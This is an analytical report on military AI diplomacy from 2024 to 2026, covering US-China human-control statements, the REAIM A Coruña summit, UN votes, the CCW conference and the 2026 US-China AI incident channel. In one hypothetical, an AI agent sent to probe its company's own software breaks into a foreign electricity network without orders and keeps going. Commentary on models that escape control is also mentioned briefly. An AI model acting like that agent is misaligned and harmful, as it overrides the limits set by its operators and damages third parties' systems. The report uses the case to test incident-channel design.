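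Only two months earlier, China had declined to adopt the Seoul Blueprint, which repeated that broader promise. When a reporter asked what had changed, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would not explain Beijing's reasons but said that the two countries "did not have this agreement at Woodside" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The sentence on military AI reads like a compromise, since China's 2021 paper had asked the major powers to develop military AI prudently and the Americans favoured the word "responsible".

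Sullivan saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He thought the longer-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in those fields. He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, which he said covers ways of avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. Confidence-building measures also belong under risk reduction.

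The statement was a limited confidence-building measure. Both governments promised something they apparently intended to do anyway, and neither offered a way to verify it or explained what human control requires. A government that secretly wanted automatic launch would have lost little by agreeing, so the statement is weak evidence about Chinese plans. It was useful mainly as a public standard that later officials on either side could quote. Sullivan had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would keep to it, and he declined to predict further steps.

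Five months later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) still listed a bilateral dialogue on military AI among the options for American policy. By then there were new obstacles. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that intensified talk of an AI arms race, and the two governments disagreed about how large a role the UN should have. A Chinese participant writes in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that unofficial Track II meetings continued quietly through these years, on subjects including loss of control over AI, the meaning of basic terms, and confidence-building measures. The two governments did not agree to form an incident channel until September 2026.

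## Military AI diplomacy after the United States stepped back, 2025 to 2026

The United States stopped work on the Declaration some time after the last official count of endorsing states, which dates from the end of 2024. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reported that the United States "has suspended its efforts" despite considerable support among like-minded states. The article gives no date for the suspension and quotes no official.

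Two other sources narrow the date of the suspension a little. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, says the United States joined a regional consultation for the REAIM summits on 5 June 2025, so the Trump administration had not yet dropped military AI diplomacy altogether. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* referred to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration, meaning training and technical help for less experienced militaries. If this means the work had ended, the suspension came in 2025 or the first weeks of 2026.

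The United States suspended its work on the Political Declaration, but Just Security does not report that any state has withdrawn its endorsement. Other endorsing states, such as Canada and Japan, can still follow the ten measures without it. The joint work in the plenary and the working groups, however, depended on the United States. The group on testing lost the most, because the United States had helped lead it and had far more experience testing military AI than most other members.

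### A Coruña

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the closing document, "Pathways to Action". Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* gives 39, perhaps because a few governments joined late. Either figure is less than half of those present, whereas about 60 of the 100 countries at the Seoul summit had adopted its Blueprint.

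Neither the United States nor China endorsed the document. China had already declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, but the United States had endorsed both earlier REAIM documents, so its absence was the main change. The number of other governments endorsing also fell by more than 20, which is harder to explain.

Just Security's article on the summit links the missing endorsements to the specificity of the text. The Seoul Blueprint was a broad list of principles, while "Pathways to Action" recommended specific steps, including robust procurement rules and procedures for testing and validating systems. The article acknowledges that no government gave official reasons. Its explanation doesn't fit China well, because China had also declined to endorse the vaguer Blueprint. It may better fit governments that were willing to endorse principles but had no procurement rules.

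Horowitz and Kahn, who had argued for confidence-building measures since 2020, blamed the wider split between the great powers, and especially between the United States and Europe. They argued that governments unsure of their future relations with the United States or China hesitate to sign principles that either country might later oppose. They also noted that both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

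Horowitz and Kahn advised middle powers to carry on, and thought that scaling back until American policy settled would be a mistake. REAIM had never depended on American leadership in the way the Declaration did, because the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain had started or hosted its summits. Horowitz and Kahn suggested that REAIM take on some of the Declaration's capacity-building work. They wrote that its organisers should always invite the United States and China but should not worry about how much the two take part.

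This is sensible advice for a programme of training and assistance. An army that has just bought its first targeting software needs to know how to test it, and Dutch or Korean officers could teach that. But it gives up much of the original proposals' purpose, which was to reassure rivals. A REAIM without the United States and China may make Kenyan or Spanish systems safer, but Washington and Beijing learn nothing about each other from it.

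Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, would rather use the leverage that middle powers have over the United States. American military AI depends on foreign chipmaking, and Washington has organised its suppliers in an initiative called Pax Silica. The Netherlands makes advanced chipmaking equipment, and South Korea processes and designs chips. Ariga proposes that members make access to shared computing and joint projects conditional on common standards for testing, documentation and incident reporting. This could affect American systems, which a training programme abroad would not. The difficulty, which she partly concedes, is that allies also depend on American software and updates, as they do with the F-35 fighter. A government that fears losing those updates will not press very hard for test records.

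### Three votes in New York

The UN General Assembly voted on three texts about AI and weapons on 1 December 2025. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote totals.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | For |
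| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |

Resolution 80/58 succeeded the Dutch and South Korean text of 2024, which the United States had supported. The main addition was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate described a gradual process with no fixed endpoint, according to an automatic transcript of the debate in the General Assembly's disarmament committee (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The United States objected to where this might lead, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The open endpoint was meant to make the process easier to join, but it can't have reassured the United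 States.

Russia also voted against the resolution, but for different reasons. Its delegate repeated Moscow's objection to terms that international law does not define, and told the committee that the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach". He also said it exaggerated the risks, arguing that AI in weapons could reduce errors. Iran, which abstained, thought "responsible application" was an ambiguous phrase that could be used to restrict other countries' access to the technology. Washington had done much to spread the vocabulary that Moscow and Tehran were resisting, yet it voted against a resolution that used it.

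The resolution on nuclear command demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until they eliminate their nuclear weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of them had already promised human control in their 2022 joint paper.

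The resolution's wording may explain why the three governments voted against it. It covers whole systems, not just the "critical" actions in the 2022 promise, and treats human control as a stopgap before disarmament. A state can reject that framing and still keep a person in charge of launches, so the vote doesn't show that London or Paris changed its policy. But the vote wasted an opportunity, because a rival trying to judge whether the three governments still meant what they wrote in 2022 now also had to consider their vote against a similar sentence.

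### The June exchanges

The informal exchanges, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN meeting devoted to military AI as a whole. The United States did not attend. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, an account by the digital rights campaigners Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, reports that Israel took no active part.

Much of the discussion was about systems that recommend targets or courses of action to commanders. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the example of Maven, the software that American forces used to help pick targets in Iran during the air campaign of February to April 2026. Participants worried that such tools speed up decisions and leave less time for judgement, which increases the risk of unintended escalation. The United States, which was best placed to describe how Maven had performed, did not attend.

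Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The participants agreed only that further talks would be useful. Joris and colleagues point out that only one hour of the thirteen-session programme covered existing and proposed rules, and that companies hardly featured although they build and maintain much of the technology.

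Most states wanted the UN to set up a permanent process, according to Just Security, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several wanted it to concentrate on particular subjects, such as confidence-building measures. China supported a new UN process and accused the United States, which was absent, of overseeing its AI companies too weakly. Russia said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the big powers, and proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission. Just Security calls this suggestion "perhaps mischievous", because American objections to an agenda item on emerging technology had kept that commission from meeting formally earlier in the year.

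According to Just Security, the Trump administration would almost certainly stay out of any UN process, but the process could still count as universal if every state may join. That is a reasonable test for a body that writes general rules. A confidence-building measure has to meet a harder test because it needs the relevant states to take part. If the United States is absent, Chinese officers cannot use the measure to ask American officers what a drone will do.

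### Autumn 2026

The First Committee met in October, a month before the conference that would decide the future of the separate talks on autonomous weapons. States that wanted a working group on military AI therefore had to either launch it before they knew how it would overlap with those talks or wait another year. It is not clear which they chose. In the committee, 163 states backed the annual resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, up from 156 a year earlier.

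The conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording shrank.

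| When | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly specifying and codifying existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
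| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. He blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but his account puts more of the blame on Russia. Both countries had weakened the text, but the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind and opposed the word to the end. The result commits states to two more years of discussion and leaves open whether anything they produce will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

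### Why support fell

Domestic politics best explains the change in the American position. The United States endorsed the Seoul Blueprint and voted for the first UN resolution on military AI in late 2024, then opposed the second a year later, after a change of president. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Ariga quotes, aims for "military AI dominance" and wants frontier models in operational use within 30 days of their public release. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is nearly the opposite of the public commitment to testing that Horowitz and Scharre had proposed. Foreign planners who read the strategy will expect the United States to skip tests, even if it does not.

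The change in mood was evident that February, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites press reports that American forces relied on Anthropic's Claude in the Iran campaign hours later. The limits on use that Anthropic wanted in its contract were of a kind the Declaration never contained.

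American politics explains much less about China and Russia, which had already turned down some of these texts while Biden was president.

The Trump administration's mistrust of the UN is well documented. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against a UN scientific panel on AI, according to Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). This mistrust explains the vote on resolution 80/58 and the US absence in June. It doesn't explain the suspension of the Declaration, an American text that belonged to no UN body and gave nobody central control of anything, or A Coruña, since REAIM is not a UN process either. The administration's later dealings with Beijing showed that it was willing to hold some talks on AI risk, so it may object to large meetings as much as to the UN.

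A Just Security article argues that states with strong militaries have grown wary of limits on AI after seeing how well it works in combat. The timing only partly supports this. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza were already under way when some 60 governments adopted the Blueprint in September 2024. The American air campaign in Iran began after the A Coruña summit, so it might help explain Washington's absence in June but not the missing signatures in February. The other Just Security article finds little evidence that military AI delivers what its sellers promise, and argues that they created much of the fear of falling behind, though that fear could still keep a defence ministry from signing.

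Ariga describes these governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, each unwilling to accept limits that might leave it at a disadvantage. But "Pathways to Action" is not enforceable, so a state could have signed it and changed nothing. The fear of disadvantage makes more sense if governments expected voluntary recommendations to become rules later.

Some of the missing support may have moved to the UN. Afina reports that many states in the 2025 consultations preferred to hold intergovernmental talks in UN bodies rather than in outside initiatives. While endorsements at REAIM fell from about 60 to fewer than 40, votes for the UN resolution on military AI rose from 159 to 167. In the 2026 SIPRI Yearbook, Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin conclude that global efforts on AI and security grew in breadth and depth during 2025. However, the two totals don't measure the same thing, because voting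 for a meeting commits a government to less than endorsing testing rules does.

The American withdrawal did so much damage because voluntary norms are weak. The American and Soviet navies each had their own reasons to attend the yearly Incidents at Sea reviews, but the Declaration's meetings depended on the United States to call them, and nobody lost a legal right when it stopped. Campaigners conclude that only binding law will work. The November conference complicates that argument, because its consensus rule let Russia strike out a verb that most of the parties wanted, while the 35 governments at A Coruña could at least adopt their text without Russia. Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty should now negotiate one elsewhere. They could probably get one, but without Russian or American signatures.

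## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

While the United States stayed away from the UN's talks on military AI, it discussed AI with China directly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The agreement grew out of trade talks, and most of the American details about it come from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

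President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue, a phrase that describes an agenda more than an agreement. That week the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued that no time would be good for US-China AI diplomacy but that 2026 was much better than 2024. It wanted American officials to work closely with the companies that build frontier models, because they know the products best, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

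Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each government could notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said that, as "with any cross-border activity", it was very important for the two leading AI powers to become more transparent to each other.

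China's commerce ministry also treated AI as part of trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman described the New York discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. It was the first only within the trade talks, because officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results late on Friday 25 September, and Beijing published its own the next day. Both included the AI dialogue and the incident channel. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's statement, the two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) calls that statement light on details.

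Both governments continued to compete. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached a new agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

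### Two sets of texts

The White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and chose the new name himself, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so the name could lead readers to think that the channel covered only future systems. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese government continued to write "AI".

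The table compares what each side has published or said.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence | AI |
| Dialogue (September) | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
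| Human control (September) | Absent from the passage on AI | AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Exchange of methods for testing models (November) | Bessent expected it | Absent from the account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions |

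The September texts are so similar that the governments must have worked from the same draft or notes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. China's account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, adds that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". So the incident channel is well attested.

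Bessent is the only source for two later points. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. This was a forecast, and China has not confirmed it. The other point is the understanding on military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, presents the sentence on human control as Xi's own statement and does not list it as something the presidents agreed.

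AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes Bessent wording the understanding in three different ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, that breaks the first promise but not the third. A single drone that fires on a patrol boat by itself may not break the third either, because nobody would call that a major operation. Human involvement is also a weaker requirement than human control. For example, the Patriot crews of 2003 were involved when they shot down friendly aircraft.

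There are still reasons to believe him. China had asked the major powers in 2021 to keep weapons under human control, and Xi had agreed to a similar sentence about nuclear weapons with Joe Biden in Lima in 2024. One of the two Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting left out points that the other confirmed a few hours later, so an omission from a Chinese readout doesn't prove much. But in that case both governments eventually published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. Until Beijing does that for military decisions, neither country's officers have a shared text to follow.

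### Does the channel work?

There is no public sign that the US-China incident channel exists yet. More than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent was still saying that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, which suggests that they had not yet set it up.

No public report shows that officials held the November exchange as a separate meeting. On 24 November, a caption on Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next"), still described the dialogue as due in November. Washington may count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) refers to "a new Shenzhen dialogue". A conversation between the two presidents would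 satisfy the words "by November", but it could hardly settle how a duty officer should handle a call.

The officials had left most of the practical questions for that exchange. In early October a Chinese state-media account published Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in the November AI dialogue"), which drew on people close to the Chinese negotiators. They said time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The governments still had to define a major risk and decide which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They also had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if a government failed to report one.

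The American side has been no clearer. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 2026 texts contain one clause about the channel, whereas the 1963 hotline memorandum specified even the number of teleprinters.

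Definitions may be harder to agree on than equipment. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a risk to the security of the party and the regime as well as to international security. Yuyuan Tantian lists deepfakes that damage social trust among the harms AI governance should address. Beijing might therefore want to report a foreign model that spreads political rumours in China, but Washington would regard many such cases as ordinary speech. Governments also got stuck on definitions when they tried to agree on confidence-building measures for cyberspace.

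Yuyuan Tantian also wants other countries to have a voice. This will not be easy to reconcile with the American position. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation at the Shenzhen summit. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### A measure to reduce risk, run by trade officials

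Lonergan considers the dialogue and the channel confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not limit either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between the two, and nobody could enforce or verify them. She therefore judges them by whether they make the rivals less opaque and help them communicate. By that standard, the measures don't need to limit AI, but a lack of detail is a failure because a channel that nobody knows how to use doesn't do either.

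The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risk and AI, also treats the channel as a way to reduce risk. Its assessment, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), came out on 25 September, a few hours before the White House released its list, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement. It argues, in its full title, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". By this test, which differs from Lonergan's, a well-designed line could still fail if officials left it unused until a crisis. History supports the Institute's view. The American and Soviet navies met every year to review incidents, while China declined the Pentagon's call within hours of the balloon's destruction in 2023.

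In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published just before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren recommended a standing dialogue that would draw on the 1998 agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argued that such talks last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The precedent is only partly encouraging, since the meetings under that agreement stopped for more than two years after December 2021.

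The channel may be safer as part of trade talks than military ones. Beijing has cut military contacts to show displeasure, but it needs the tariff talks and may be slower to cut them. However, the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months in September, and if the truce breaks down, the incident channel could end too.

Analysts disagree about how much trust the two sides need before they cooperate on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes frequent contact between technical experts in government agencies, without bargaining, and leaves red lines and limits on releasing models until some trust has returned. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, argues that the two countries need mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The Center seems to be right about a channel, since Washington and Moscow agreed on the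 hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when they can't have trusted each other much. The case for waiting is stronger for limits on models, because a government that kept to a limit while its rival cheated would fall behind.

### A drone, an agent and a dangerous model

No incident is known to have passed through the channel, so the best way to examine the design is to try it on imaginary ones. In each of the cases below, one government has to decide whether to warn the other. Let *R* be the harm it expects from sending a warning, such as embarrassment or lost secrets. Let *d* be the chance that the other government finds out anyway, and *S* the harm that would follow if it found out after a silence. Let *h* be the harm from the incident that a warning would spare the sender itself. Sending the warning is worthwhile if

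*d* × *S* + *h* > *R*

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | *d* | *S* | *h* | Cost of silence | *R* | Worth sending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military drone malfunctions and hits a foreign ship | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| An AI agent breaks into foreign networks without orders | 0.1 | 50 | 3 | 8 | 10 | No |
| A company finds that its model could cause mass harm | 0.05 | 50 | 20 | 22.5 | 30 | No |

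If an American drone lost its link and flew into a Chinese coastguard vessel, China would know within minutes that something had happened and probably whose drone it was. The United States would have every reason to call, so the difficulty would be getting China to believe its account. As the earlier patrol boat example showed, a denial alone is much less convincing than a recall and shared fault data.

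The Cold War measures were built for this kind of event. The Incidents at Sea Agreement gave captains rules for the encounter, and naval attachés exchanged information afterwards. The 2026 channel provides only a way to talk, and it runs through officials who negotiate tariffs and would have to consult a naval commander before they could say anything useful. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications would suit a drone incident much better, provided that it covers uncrewed vehicles.

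The Shenzhen understanding could even discourage governments from reporting unintended incidents caused by AI. A government that has promised to always keep humans involved would be admitting that it broke its promise or lost control, so it might prefer to say nothing. This matters less if the promise covers only major operations.

In one possible incident, an American company tells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, to look for weaknesses in the company's own software. The agent gets into a Chinese electricity company's network and keeps going. Chinese defenders see an intrusion that looks like espionage or preparation for an attack, and they may not know that it came from an AI or from the United States.

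A warning would be more useful here than in the drone case. The sender could pass on the addresses the agent was using and the times it got in, and Chinese engineers could compare them with their own records. If the company then switched the agent off, the intrusion would stop. That would prove that the Americans controlled the agent, but not that it had broken in without orders. An intelligence service caught in the same network could send the same message and blame a runaway program.

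Timing helps to distinguish an accident from espionage. A spy has little reason to report an operation that nobody has noticed, so a warning that arrives before the victim finds the intruder is strong evidence of an accident. But this is also when a government is most tempted to keep quiet. In the table, the expected loss is 8 from silence and 10 from a warning. If better detection raised the chance of discovery from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected loss from silence would rise to 13, and the government would do better to send the warning. Good defences on one side therefore make the other side more likely to report an accident.

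The closest Cold War rule is the clause on command networks in the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, but it obliged a government to stop only its own forces, not private companies. Washington may also learn about the agent later than Beijing does. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, has suggested confidence-building measures for AI-enabled cyber incidents and considers misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. Such misuse would also be easier to report than the runaway agent, since neither government would have to accept blame for the attack.

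Testers at a company might discover that its newest AI model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. It is doubtful that this would count as an "incident", because nobody would have been hurt and there would be no action for the other government to misread.

The two countries have a stronger common interest here than in the other cases, since an epidemic would reach both. But the warning itself is dangerous because it tells a rival what is possible, and perhaps which company to steal from. The sender would also need to know about the danger, and Washington no longer requires developers to report very large training runs. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation before the federal government did. A US state can require companies to disclose information, but it can't represent the country on a hotline.

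A message would also not be enough, because neither president can recall a model that a company has already released for anyone to download. In 1967, a government that received a hotline call could hold back its ships. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would do more good, because each side could look for the same danger in its own companies' models without learning anything about the other's. Abiri, in Caixin, wants the two governments to go on to address what developers must do before they release a system. Such a rule about conduct would have no real counterpart in the agreements on ships and missiles.

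The channel as announced is therefore an awkward fit. Cold War practice is most useful for the drone, which belongs more naturally to the separate military memorandum, while the dialogue's own subjects are closer to the agent and the model. Brookings distinguishes governance, which makes crises caused by military AI less likely, from preparedness, which limits their effects. An incident channel is a form of preparedness, so it can do little about a dangerous model before somebody uses it.

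### Old proposals or new alarm

The agreement resembles several earlier proposals. In 2021, CNAS suggested a hotline for incidents between autonomous systems, and in 2024, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge called for an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing. These ideas could have travelled through unofficial talks in which American and Chinese experts discussed confidence-building measures. Yuyuan Tantian consulted a central participant in such talks for its article on the November agenda.

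But the proposals had been available for years. The Biden administration knew of them and held talks in Geneva without establishing a channel, so some other change must explain why the two governments acted in 2026.

Alarm about new models is the most likely reason for the agreement. The announcement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation, according to ChinaTechNews.com. The Center for American Progress described a public letter about slowing, or "pacing", the most advanced AI, and wanted the September meeting to signal that the governments took the idea seriously. Chinese commentary focused on models that escape or run out of control. In November, Bessent complained that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used for cyberattacks. Because this came two months after the agreement, it is weak evidence of his motives at the time, but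 the American proposal had been about national security incidents from the start.

It also helped that Trump and Xi met often, in May, September and November, with a fourth meeting planned. Bessent called that frequency unprecedented for a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Leaders who meet this often need results to announce, and agreeing to a channel without details commits them to little.

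The form of the agreement is also not evidence that the think tanks in particular influenced it. The "red telephone" had already made hotlines a familiar idea, and commentators made the comparison as soon as the plan became public. More specific measures, such as rules for how drones approach each other or advance notice of large training runs, would be evidence of the analysts' influence, but the published texts contain none. Godek and Elmgren's paper is the closest match because it combines a dialogue with an incident mechanism. It appeared after the two governments had arranged to meet, so it could have influenced what they discussed but not their decision to talk.
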